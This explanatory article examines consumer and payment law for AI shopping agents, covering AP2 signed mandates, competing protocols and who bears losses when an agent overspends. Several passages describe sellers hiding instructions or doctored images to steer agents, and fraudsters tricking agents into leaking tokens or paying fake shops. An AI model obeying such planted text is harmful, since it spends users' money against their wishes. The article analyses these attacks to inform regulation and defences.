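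A shopper who knows that the salesperson is a machine still can't tell whether there is really only one pair of shoes left. The AI Act separately prohibits AI systems that distort people's decisions through manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Paying an extra €39 for the shoes would be unlikely to count as significant harm. Busch calls the wording comparatively vague and its application to shopping agents untested.

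The proposed Digital Fairness Act would do more about the interface around a sales agent's conversations with customers. Deceptive design means arranging an interface so that people choose what suits the business, for example by hiding the cancel button or showing a false countdown. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act already forbids this on online platforms such as marketplaces, and Article 10 of the proposed Act would add a ban to general consumer law. Regulators can prove a false countdown with a screenshot, but they may need thousands of conversations to prove that a sales agent misleads people, because the agent can word its claims differently for every customer.

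### Sellers that manipulate the buyer's agent

Some manipulative sales tactics may stop working when an AI agent does the shopping. Busch presumes that agents are immune to "confirm-shaming", where the button for refusing an offer reads something like "No thanks, I hate saving money". They may also be less affected by nagging and countdown timers. He treats this as a plausible but unproven benefit, because researchers still disagree about how far language models share human biases.

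Other tricks work only on agents. A seller can hide instructions in a web page (a form of prompt injection) or alter a product photo so that the agent misinterprets it, though no person would notice the change. The DRCF paper raises the milder possibility that shops will arrange their websites to highlight offers in ways that appeal to agents. Researchers have begun to measure how often such methods succeed.

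In a July 2026 paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, Busch lists the lack of any provision protecting agents from manipulation among the most urgent gaps in EU consumer law. He also asks whether the rules on misleading and aggressive practices still serve their purpose when software makes the purchase. He doesn't work through the legal test, but the directive's wording supports his worry. A practice breaches those rules only if it is likely to affect a decision taken by a consumer. If the user said "buy me running shoes" on Monday and the agent read the shop's lie on Tuesday, it isn't obvious which consumer decision the lie affected.

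The size of the gap depends on what the shop did and whether the user approved the purchase. The table applies the EU and UK tests to shoes that are really on final sale.

| What the shop does | The user confirms the purchase | The agent buys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Its web page falsely promises free returns | Misleading | Probably misleading, because the page is likely to deceive people who read it |
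| Only its data feed for agents falsely promises free returns | Misleading if the agent repeats the promise to the user | Unclear |
| Hidden text instructs agents to choose these shoes | Unclear, because what the user sees may all be true | Unclear |
| It writes an accurate description in a form that agents tend to favour | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |

The false data feed is the easier of the unclear cases to bring within the law. The feed contains false information, so the only doubt is whether it caused a consumer to make a decision. Contract law treats the agent's order as the user's own act when the shop seeks payment, so it would be odd not to treat the order as the user's decision when the user complains that the shop lied to get it. The shop could reply that contract law attributes the agent's acts to the user, whereas deception concerns belief, and the user had no belief about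 returns. It could also argue that courts should not stretch a law that carries large fines. These objections have some force, but a court that accepted them would let shops lie to any customer who shops through an agent.

Hidden instructions don't fit the tests well, since "choose these shoes" isn't a false statement. The general clause on professional standards is a better basis, because no respectable shop could justify secretly taking control of a customer's agent. But the authority would still have to show a likely effect on the average consumer's economic behaviour, which is hard to do when the average consumer can't see the text.

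An authority might get round this by using the directive's rule for practices that target a particular group, which measures the effect on the average member of that group. It could argue that text only software can read targets people who shop through agents, and then assess how the text affects their purchases. That would need no new benchmark, and CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) found no need to revise the average-consumer standard fundamentally. But agents differ from one another more sharply than people do. The same text might redirect every purchase by one company's agent and have no effect on another's, and a software update could reverse the result, so the authority would have to decide which agents' users to count.

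The CMA's research paper offers some support for a flexible reading. It says that recent enforcement has depended on the effects on consumers' decision-making, however new the technology. Hidden text is clearly a problem if those effects include the outcome for the consumer, but if they are limited to the consumer's own thinking, the CMA could have a harder case than its confident tone suggests.

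US law may cope better, because its test for unfairness is based on injury. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling against a website that let people create and send cheques without properly verifying that they had the right to use the bank account, which allowed fraudsters to draw on strangers' accounts. The website had injured the account holders in a way they couldn't reasonably avoid, even though it hadn't deceived them and many had never heard of it. By the same reasoning, the FTC could act against hidden text that cost a million users a few dollars each, since a small harm to many people can count as substantial. The shop's best defence would be that users could have avoided the injury by asking to confirm each purchase, but that defence is weak if the confirmation screen would have shown them nothing wrong.

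### Whether existing law is enough

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, is among those who argue that existing law is enough. Laws on deception don't mention any particular technology, so an American law that has covered deceptive practices since 1938 could be applied to television and later to websites. On this view, agents are one more sales channel. Detailed rules written in 2026 might fit that year's products and hold back better ones, while a government can protect shoppers by giving its regulators more staff to enforce existing law. The CMA leans this way on AI generally, saying it doesn't believe that "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation is right for the UK".

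This argument is strong for misleading advertisements and sales agents that make false claims. The UPC decision, the DoNotPay settlement and Meta's revised terms all came from general law. The argument also fits Ferguson's position, because if an agent isn't an independent actor, the law can always reach a company behind it.

Critics reply that the law can apply to agents and still leave large gaps. Busch warns that without specific rules, people who delegate their shopping would have less protection than people who shop for themselves. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have a stake in the outcome, although CERRE states that they are not responsible for the contents. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, especially for the developers of AI models. The CMA, for example,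 holds the shop responsible for its sales agent. If a flaw in one developer's model causes agents at a thousand shops to invent discounts, only the developer can correct it, and the shops can do no more than complain to the developer.

Regulators have voiced some of the same doubts. In April 2026, MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reported on a DRCF blog post that described autonomous systems as blurring liability, consent and user control. According to the post, firms themselves wanted outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy. In November the DRCF's four regulators wrote to ministers about personal agents, setting out what they expect of the firms that launch them (DRCF, 2026).

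The disagreement over whether a new statute is needed is much narrower in particular cases. General law plainly covers false advertising by providers, so a new statute would add little there. It is unclear whether general law also covers the manipulation of agents, and a court could take years to settle this. In the meantime, honest shops would lose sales to dishonest ones.

A short amendment to consumer law might be enough. English fraud law once had a similar problem, because judges understood deceiving as making a person believe something false, which seemed to rule out deceiving a machine. Parliament dealt with this in section 2(5) of the Fraud Act 2006, which allows a false representation to count even if it is submitted only to a machine. A similar provision in consumer law would cover the false data feed. Hidden commands would need a separate rule against interfering with a consumer's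 agent, drafted so that shops could still write clear product descriptions for software. To distinguish the two, lawmakers might ask whether the shop would be willing to show the user the same text.

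## How a purchase is traced to an agent and to the user's permission

Before a bank or court can apply the law to the $189 shoes, it has to establish which agent placed the order, for whom, within what limits, and what the seller was offering at the time. The shop's records would look the same if the user had typed in the order.

An ordinary login is poor evidence of which agent made a purchase or whether the user permitted it. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords. A shop may then be unable to tell the agent from the user, and nobody can say with confidence who did what. The specialists want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person it acts for.

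### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes the other. Software combines the secret key with a document to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the secret key's holder signed exactly that document. If someone later changes a price in the document from $189 to $149, the check fails.

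The signature shows only that someone used a particular key. Other evidence, such as a bank's record of issuing the key to a customer, must connect it to a person. A phone can strengthen the connection by keeping the key locked until the phone's owner passes a fingerprint or face check.

Payment records also use hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Even a tiny change to the document produces a different code, so one record can refer to an exact version of another without revealing its contents.

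### AP2 when the user is present

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a way to create signed mandates for agents' purchases. The specification is voluntary and still in development. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the current version.

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles: the shopping agent, the seller, the seller's payment processor, a "credential provider" such as a digital wallet, and a "trusted surface" (the screen on which the user approves the deal). One company can fill several roles. The trusted surface and every check of a mandate must run on ordinary, predictable code, never on a language model. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that this is because AP2's designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

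There are two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the money. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase with the user present:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the seller signs the resulting offer.
2. The trusted surface shows the user both mandates. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Each mandate contains a hash of the seller's offer.
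3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
4. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the seller, which compares the mandate with the current cart. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this offer.
5. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and the seller signs one for the order.

Because the seller signs first, it can't later change the terms unnoticed. In the documentation's sample purchase of a pair of sneakers, the signed offer includes the price, the delivery method and a 30-day returns policy. A seller who had signed that offer could hardly claim afterwards that the shoes were on final sale. But AP2 leaves the contents of the offer to other specifications, so it doesn't guarantee that an offer will include a returns policy.

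If the credential provider shares the payment mandate with the card network, the network sees the seller, the amount, the card and the hash of the offer, but not the shopping list. The network could try to identify the goods by hashing every offer the seller might have made to find a match. AP2 prevents this by requiring a type of signature that contains random data, which makes it impractical to reproduce the hash by guessing.

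In a dispute, an adjudicator can recalculate the hash of the offer, check that both mandates refer to it, and match each receipt to its mandate. If everything agrees, these records are good evidence of what the seller offered, what the trusted surface presented for approval, and what the user paid.

### When the user is absent

When a user says "buy running shoes for up to $150" and leaves, there is not yet a specific purchase to approve. Under AP2, the agent must first restate what it thinks the user wants. The user then approves "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a specific purchase. The limits can cover sellers, products, quantities, amounts, cards and dates. An open mandate also contains the agent's public key, so that nobody else can use it.

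When the agent finds a suitable offer, it fills in "closed" mandates for that offer and signs them with its own key. The credential provider compares the open and closed payment mandates, and the seller compares the open and closed checkout mandates. Each must refuse the purchase if it breaks a limit they can see. If either can't tell whether the purchase fits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished deal.

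A compromised agent might use one permission twice, for example by buying a $140 pair from each of two shops. Each purchase is under $150, but the user wanted only one pair. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate in this way unless the previous attempt was rejected, and suggests that ordinary code, not the model, control the agent's key. Credential providers and networks may also refuse the second purchase, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Preventing the second purchase therefore depends largely on how carefully the agent provider wrote its software.

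### Whose signature is it?

AP2 allows two ways of signing for the user. In one, a bank or another issuer gives the user a digital credential in advance, and the trusted surface signs with that credential's key. EMVCo (2026), the technical body that produces the card industry's common specifications, published a draft format for such credentials in June.

In the other, the agent provider shows the deal in its own app, obtains the user's approval and signs with its own key. This is simpler to launch, since the user needs no credential beforehand. But the resulting mandate is the provider's signed statement that the user approved, and it doesn't contain the user's signature. The sample sneaker purchase in AP2's documentation works this way.

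In a dispute between the user and the shop, the provider may be a reasonable witness, though less so if it earned a commission. If the user complains that the provider's own app never showed the price, the provider is giving evidence about its own conduct. A credential issued by someone else would therefore give the user stronger evidence against the provider.

### The check that should stop the $189 purchase

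Suppose the user has approved open mandates for one pair of running shoes at no more than $150, and the agent tries to buy the $189 pair. AP2 records amounts in cents. A simplified record might look like this:

| | What the user approved | What the agent submitted | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's key | Key A | Signature made with key A | Everyone who receives the mandates | Pass |
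| Seller | Shop 1, 2 or 3 | Shop 2 | Seller and credential provider | Pass |
| Product | One pair of model X, Y or Z, size 9 | One pair of model Y, size 9 | Seller | Pass |
| Amount | At most 15000 | 18900 | Credential provider, and the network if involved | Fail |
| Time | Before 5 p.m. | 4.20 p.m. | Everyone who receives the mandates | Pass |
| Returns | No limit set | Final sale | Nobody | Not checked |

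The amount check, which AP2 calls `payment.amount_range`, should stop the purchase. Since 18,900 is more than 15,000, the credential provider must refuse to issue a token and must return a signed receipt recording the error. In the documentation's sample, a $199 pair passes the same check because the limit is $200.

The seller's checks wouldn't catch the overspend. The limits that AP2 defines for checkout mandates cover sellers and products, not prices, so the seller may not know about the $150 limit. This protects the user's bargaining position, because a seller who knew the limit could raise a $120 price to $150. But it also makes it harder for the user to rely on the law of mistake, since the seller may have had no reason to suspect a mistake. The seller's payment processor may have seen the limit, and the user could argue that the seller should have known what its processor knew, but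 no court has decided whether that argument works.

The amount check also depends on the mandate stating the user's limit correctly. The agent drafts the mandate, and AP2 doesn't require a maximum. If the agent writes 20000 cents ($200) instead of the user's $150 limit and the user approves without noticing, the $189 purchase passes every check. Confusion over units could cause a larger error. The documentation says the maximum must be a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50, which looks like dollars. If two programs used different units, a $150 limit could become $1.50 or $15,000.

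None of this helps at a shop that doesn't support mandates. There, the user has only whatever limits the payment token itself carries.

### What the neighbouring systems prove

In March 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. It creates a tamper-resistant record that links the user's identity and instructions to what the agent did. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards association, says that AP2 standardises how consent is defined and communicated, while Verifiable Intent standardises how it is represented and verified as evidence. The two overlap, however, because AP2 also has rules for verifying mandates. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* names Adyen, Fiserv and Worldpay among the payment companies that support Verifiable Intent.

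Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signatures to identify agents. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells chargeback services, describes these signatures as single-use and valid for one merchant and a limited time. A shop could use them to admit agents it recognises. They wouldn't expose an agent that poses as a human visitor, as Amazon accuses Perplexity's Comet of doing, because it wouldn't sign.

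Two other protocols handle the shopping itself. Stripe and OpenAI maintain the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which handles the checkout and passes payment details in a token. Google, Shopify and other companies developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which also covers product search and order tracking. UCP has an extension for carrying AP2 mandates, but it is active only when both the business and the platform support it, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

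| System | What it can help prove | What it leaves open about the shoes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Intent | That an action is linked to a particular user's recorded instructions | Whether the recorded instructions were what the user meant | Open specification; contributed to the FIDO Alliance |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | That a recognised agent contacted this shop at this time | Whether the user allowed $189 | Available to merchants and developers |
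| Agentic Commerce Protocol | That the agent had a valid token for the payment | Whether the token's maximum came from the user or from the cart | Open source; adoption is optional |
| Universal Commerce Protocol without AP2 | What the agent and the shop exchanged about the order | What limits the user had approved | In use; adoption is optional |

A shop can use these systems together, identifying the agent through Visa's protocol, receiving the order through the Universal Commerce Protocol and checking the user's permission through AP2. But it has to build support for each one, so a small shop may well support only the one that brings in customers.

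### The standards bodies' work so far

The FIDO Alliance, best known for standards that replace passwords, announced on 28 April 2026 that Google had donated AP2 and that Mastercard was contributing Verifiable Intent. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the donation as a way to keep AP2 independent of any one platform.

The FIDO Alliance describes the two contributions as an initial foundation for specifications that its payments working group will write. It has not adopted AP2 as a finished standard. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group, on how users delegate authority to agents, with vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. The NIST specialists describe the alliance's work on tying agents to users' identities as still in its early phases.

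These companies have the expertise to write a workable standard and the market power to get it used. But none of the chairs or vice-chairs comes from a consumer organisation, and many of them work for companies that a user could face in a dispute. This could affect decisions that look technical, such as how long a company must keep a mandate or whether the user gets a copy.

EMVCo is working on permissions that cover more than one purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. Suppose the agent spends $70, $90 and $80 in one month, then tries to spend $75. That would bring the total to $315, which is over the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. AP2 has a budget limit, but someone must keep a running total to enforce it. If the agent used cards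 from two wallets, neither wallet would necessarily have a record of the total.

EMVCo (2026) proposed "Intent Services" in a draft framework on 1 September. These would let sellers, banks and other authorised participants register a user's instructions in a shared layer, then look them up and update them before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo may later add ways to identify the agent and to flag a payment as an agent's. Comments on the draft closed on 30 September, and nobody has to adopt it. Clinton Allen, who chairs the task force responsible, acknowledges in an interview with EMVCo that the number of existing protocols risks fragmentation. The framework is meant to coordinate them, but if only some banks and sellers adopt it, it will become one more system to support.

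NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project at NIST's cybersecurity centre. NIST (2026) asked the public about identifying agents, authorising and auditing their actions, limiting prompt injection, and non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that someone can't credibly deny what they did. There were more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

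The project is still open for comment, and NIST has not settled its scope, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE's project page. The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". The project mainly concerns organisations that run their own agents. Its guidance could shape what shops and banks build but wouldn't bind them. The AI AGENT Act would give NIST a more direct role in setting standards.

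### What a valid signature cannot show

The signature on an AP2 mandate is good evidence that someone approved a document, but intent also depends on what that person understood. AP2's documentation therefore goes too far when it describes a signed mandate as "non-repudiable" proof of the user's intent.

A fingerprint doesn't show whether the user read the words "final sale", and the NIST specialists warn that approval given by reflex undermines the accountability it was meant to provide. A provider could keep an exact copy of the screen and record how long it was open. The copy would expose a misleading screen, but the recorded time wouldn't prove that the user read it.

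A signature also doesn't show that the agent chose well. If a shop hides text on its website that makes the agent buy a $149 pair when an equally good pair costs $110 elsewhere, the user loses $39. That is as much as the agent overspent on the $189 pair, but here every signature is valid and every check passes. AP2's designers accept that a manipulated agent may make poor purchases. They rely on the limits to keep the worst case "strictly bounded", which helps against an attacker who wants thousands of dollars but does little to prevent a $39 loss.

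Vague requests are another difficulty. A user might ask for "something good for bad knees, around $150". AP2 limits products by listing acceptable product codes, so the agent must turn "good for bad knees" into specific models before the user signs. The mandate then records the agent's interpretation, which a user who doesn't know the models can't check. The agent must also turn "around $150" into a number, and $160 may be as reasonable as $150. If the request isn't for a specific product, AP2 lets the seller require the user to come back and confirm, but the seller has little reason to delay a sale.

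Supporters of mandates can fairly argue that a recorded interpretation of the user's request is far better than none, because it is made before the purchase and nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit what the agent bought. If the user asked for one pair and the mandate says ten, the error is easy to prove, provided that someone has kept the original request. AP2 keeps users' conversations with their agents out of the mandates to protect privacy, so evidence of the request has to come from somewhere else.

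### Expiry and withdrawal

AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire once the agent has had a reasonable time to finish. The mandates in its sample purchase last one hour, which suits someone who wants shoes today but is too short for someone waiting for the price to fall. An Auto Buy request can last six months, and in that time the shopper may buy the shoes elsewhere, lose a job or forget the request.

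The longer a mandate lasts, the more the user needs a way to revoke it. AP2 advises agent providers to let users manage their active mandates and to notify them even when the agent is buying alone. It doesn't set out how a bank or seller would learn that the user has revoked a mandate. If the provider's software works, the provider can stop the agent by deleting the mandate. But if an attacker has copied both the mandate and the agent's key, deleting the provider's copy won't stop the attacker, because the stolen copy will pass every check until it expires. The user could cancel the card, but that would also stop every other payment on it.

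EMVCo's Intent Services could fill this gap, since the draft would let companies share information on whether a permission is still active. Banks and sellers would have to check the service before each purchase, and the service would need reliable timestamps. If a user withdraws permission at 4.19 p.m. and the agent buys at 4.20 p.m., liability may depend on when each company received notice of the withdrawal.

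### Who can see the records

AP2 limits what each company learns. A user might approve five shops and a dozen shoe models, but the agent should show each shop only the entries that apply to its own sale, so the shop can't see which competitors the user was considering. A shared service like EMVCo's would concentrate more information in one place, because it would hold many people's standing instructions, which would reveal a lot about what they plan to buy and how much they would pay. Its operator would need strict rules on who could look up what.

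For the user, access may be a bigger problem than secrecy. AP2 lets others decide how long companies must keep mandates and how anyone can obtain them. It lists only the shopping agent and the seller as possible sources for the checkout mandate, and these are the parties the user is most likely to be complaining about. Either could lose the mandate or refuse to hand it over, even though the signature prevents them from altering it unnoticed.

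Chargeflow reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for their agents' actions and require order confirmations to stay available for at least 120 days. A confirmation shows what the agent bought but doesn't show what the user allowed. The 120 days may also be too short for EU consumers, who can have more than a year to return goods if the seller never mentioned the right of withdrawal. A simple improvement would be to send users their own copy of both mandates and receipts when the purchase goes through.

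Even a complete set of mandates wouldn't show which shops the agent searched, which offers it passed over, what it read on the seller's page or whether the provider earned a commission. That information is in the provider's logs, if the provider keeps them. The AI AGENT Act would require real-time records that users could see, but no such general duty is in force.

A log that the provider writes and stores itself is also weak evidence in the provider's favour. To strengthen it, the provider can send a hash of each day's logs to an outside body. The outside body would learn nothing about anyone's shopping, but if a court later ordered the provider to produce the logs, an expert could recalculate the hash and detect any change. The hash would still match if the software had logged the $189 purchase but not the user's original message setting the limit, because this method can't reveal what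 the provider never recorded.

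## Who bears the loss from a wrong payment

Good records can show that the agent paid $189 when the user had allowed $150, but the user probably still owes the shop the price. The user's remaining option is to seek a refund from the bank, which must normally refund an unauthorised payment, meaning one that the law treats as made without the account holder's permission. In the US, whether the payment counts as unauthorised depends partly on whether letting an agent pay is like lending a card to a friend, which regulators haven't settled.

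Payment law distinguishes between mistakes that look much the same on a bank statement.

| What goes wrong | Example | Unauthorised under US law? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals a credential | Someone copies the user's payment token and buys headphones | Yes |
| The agent exceeds its limit | It pays $189 when the limit is $150 | Probably not |
| The agent chooses badly within its limit | It pays $149 for shoes that cost $110 elsewhere | No |
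| A third party deceives the agent | Hidden text on a web page leads it to pay a fake shop | Depends on who makes the payment |

The most common wrong payments may well be bad choices within the limit the user set. Visa (2026) gave 22 AI models 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television, and the models failed 42.8% of their attempts. Payment law gives the user no refund for a poor choice, because the user permitted the payment.

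### US debit cards: Regulation E

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and other electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, and Regulation E contains the detailed rules. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

A payment doesn't count as unauthorised, however, if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device" (a card, a code or another means of reaching the account). Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable when a family member or co-worker given such a device goes beyond what the consumer allowed. So if someone lends a brother a debit card to spend $150 and he spends $189, the cardholder bears the whole $189. Once the cardholder tells the bank that the brother may no longer use the account, any later payment he makes is unauthorised,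 even if he still has the card.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for US retail banks, calls this exclusion a "trap" for people who use agents. It treats whether the exclusion applies to software as an open question.

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the agent itself can't be a person to whom the user gave access to the account. A court could decide that the user made the payment with a tool, much as contract law treats the order, in which case the payment would not be unauthorised. Or it could decide that the agent's provider made the payment after the user gave it access to the account, in which case the exclusion for payments by a person given access would apply. The user would bear the loss under either reading.

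To get a refund, the user would have to persuade the court that the provider made the payment, that the provider was authorized to spend only up to $150, and that the user never gave it an access device. Users of newer wallets could argue the last point, because the card network issues a token for the purchase and the agent never sees the card. The bank would reply that a token issued at the user's request is another means of accessing the account.

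The user must also have received no benefit, and the shoes are an obvious benefit. A user who immediately tries to return them has a much better argument than one who has worn them.

The bank must prove that a payment was authorised, which helps the user if the records are poor. A signed mandate with a $150 limit would help the user prove the overspend, but it would also help the bank prove that the user had given the provider access.

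### When the $50 and $500 limits apply

Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments to $50 if they report the loss or theft of an access device within two business days of learning of it. Its $500 limit for later reports also depends on a device having been lost or stolen. Summaries of US law often leave out this condition, saying that a debit card user loses at most $50 by reporting an unauthorised payment within two days, and at most $500 by reporting it later. The Consumer Bankers Association describes the limits this way too.

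These limits are worded for lost or stolen access devices, and the commentary confirms that they don't apply to unauthorised payments made without a device. A consumer then owes nothing for an unauthorised payment reported within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. An agent that overspends hasn't stolen anything, so the $50 limit isn't relevant. The user should owe $0 if the payment is unauthorised, and owes $189 if it falls within the exclusion.

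The $500 limit also applies only in narrow circumstances. Suppose a thief steals the user's token on Monday and the user finds out the same day. If the thief spends $189 on Tuesday, the user owes at most $50. If the thief waits until Friday and the user still hasn't told the bank, the user could owe the full $189, but only if the bank proves that reporting the theft within two business days would have prevented the payment.

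A longer delay in reporting a theft can cost the user more. If the bank sends a statement on 1 March that shows the theft, the user has until 30 April to report it. After that, the user can face unlimited liability for further payments that a timely report would have prevented.

A consumer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Under the commentary, a bank can't make consumers pay more for writing their PIN on the card. By the same reasoning, the limits would still protect a user whose agent leaked a token on a suspicious website, provided that a thief, not the agent, made the payment.

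### US credit cards: Regulation Z

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Under the regulation's commentary, the cardholder owes nothing when a thief orders online using only the card number and other details printed on the card. As with debit cards, the card issuer must prove that the use was authorised.

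When an agent overspends, however, a credit card may protect the user less than a debit card. Use of a credit card is unauthorised only if the person using it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder led others to believe, so a spending limit that the user gave only to the agent may not make the purchase unauthorised.

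A federal appeals court applied this test in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). Towers had let a pilot use its fuel card for some flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. The court held Towers liable because the fuel sellers had no reason to doubt a pilot who presented the card for the plane he was flying. The shoe seller is in a similar position because it received a valid credential and couldn't see the $150 limit. The case involved a human pilot, so a court could decide it doesn't apply to an AI agent, but the Regulation Z commentary has the same rule as Regulation E for family members and co-workers who exceed their permission.

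Credit cards protect buyers better than debit cards do against sellers who fail to deliver. Regulation Z lets a credit cardholder dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or weren't what the seller agreed to supply. The cardholder normally has to write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. Regulation E has no equivalent for debit cards, so their users depend on the card network's rules.

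### What the user could lose on the shoes

The table shows how much of the $189 the bank could leave the user to pay. The first four rows cover the agent's overspend, and the last covers a theft for comparison.

| How a court sees the payment | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The user paid, with the agent as a tool | $189 | $189 |
| The provider paid, after the user had given it access | $189 | $189 |
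| The provider paid without authority or an access device from the user, and the shoes are no benefit | $0 if reported in time | $0 to $50 |
| The same, but the shoes are a benefit | $189 | $189 |
| A thief paid with a stolen token | $50 at most if reported promptly | $0 to $50 |

These figures do not include the value of the shoes. A user who likes them and would have paid $150 is only $39 worse off. But the rules on unauthorised payments treat the $189 as a single payment and do not provide for refunding only the part above the limit.

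US law would normally leave the loss with the user, so most of the uncertainty is about whether the user can avoid it. The Consumer Bankers Association, whose members would otherwise bear many of those losses, acknowledges that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

### When someone deceives the agent

A fraudster can trick an agent into revealing a token and then use it to spend the user's money. This payment is unauthorised because the fraudster makes it, the user never permitted it, and the user gets nothing in return.

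A fraudster can also trick the agent into paying. Hidden text on a fake shop's website might convince the agent that it has found the right shoes for $140. Nobody has broken into the account, and the agent has stayed within its spending limit. US banks generally treat a payment as authorised if a fraudster tricked the consumer into making it personally. If the agent is the user's tool, a payment it was tricked into making probably counts as authorised too. A credit card user could still dispute the charge if the shoes failed to arrive, but someone whose agent paid by bank transfer might have no such remedy.

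Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer through the country's main instant-payment system, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers. The rule doesn't cover card payments, and it was written for a person who has been deceived. If a fraudster tricks an agent into paying while its user is asleep, a bank could argue that nobody deceived the user. Parliament or the regulator could fix this by treating deception of the agent as deception of its user.

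### Consent and refunds in the UK and EU

The UK wrote its Payment Services Regulations 2017 to implement the EU's second Payment Services Directive, so the two have nearly identical rules on consent. A payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer has up to 13 months to report it, but must do so without undue delay after noticing it.

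Neither text has an express exclusion like the one in Regulation E for people who lend a card. A user whose agent paid £189 could therefore argue that they had consented to only £150. The bank would answer that the agent followed the agreed procedure for giving consent, whatever the user had privately told it. The user would have the better argument if the £150 limit was part of that procedure, as it would be in a mandate the bank had agreed to accept. The bank's argument would be stronger if the user had set the limit only in a chat with the agent.

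Malcolm Dowden, an AI lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the core issue is when an agent's payment exceeds the payer's authority, whether the agent hallucinated or was pursuing its goal. According to Payment Expert (2026), existing rules on standing permissions for payments offer a partial answer, but how they apply to an agent acting in many different situations is still an open question.

If the payment was unauthorised, the user would usually lose little. When someone has used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or credential, the most the payer can usually lose is £35 in the UK and €50 in the EU. A payer who was fraudulent or grossly negligent can be liable for the full amount, but for most online purchases in the UK, the payer is liable only if they acted fraudulently.

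An authorised payment may also be refundable. If the payer didn't agree to an exact amount and the seller then took more than the payer could reasonably have expected, the payer can ask the bank for a refund within eight weeks. The rule is usually applied to hotels and car hire companies, which sometimes charge a card later for an amount the customer hasn't seen. A user who told an agent "up to £150" and was charged £189 could argue that this was more than they could reasonably have expected. The bank would say that the authorisation did specify an exact amount, since the agent agreed to £189 at the checkout. The user's argument is untested, but it doesn't require proof that the agent lacked authority.

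### Authentication when nobody is there

Banks in the UK and EU must use strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. This requires two independent checks from different categories: something the user knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). For an online purchase, the check must also produce a code that becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes.

This works when the agent asks before buying, because the user can approve €189 to a named shop, but it works poorly when the user is absent, because the price and shop aren't yet known when the user gives the instruction. A Pinsent Masons comment, reproduced in Glenbrook's *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*, describes the rules as poorly suited to agents making many payments and calls for a clear allocation of liability for errors, hallucinations and fraud.

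Agents can already buy under the current rules. Visa (2026) announced live purchases at participating European merchants on 2 July. According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, more than 30 card issuers and four merchants took part, and users authenticated with passkeys, which are login keys stored on a phone or other device.

The law also gives banks a reason to insist on these checks. If a bank does not require strong authentication when it is legally obliged to, the payer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer acted fraudulently. A bank that relaxed the checks to make agents more convenient would take on that risk.

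### The UK Treasury's consultation

The UK may change these rules. The Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, acknowledges that the 2017 regulations predate modern AI and may not fully accommodate agents. It asks whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, but doesn't propose an answer or say who should pay when an agent exceeds its limit.

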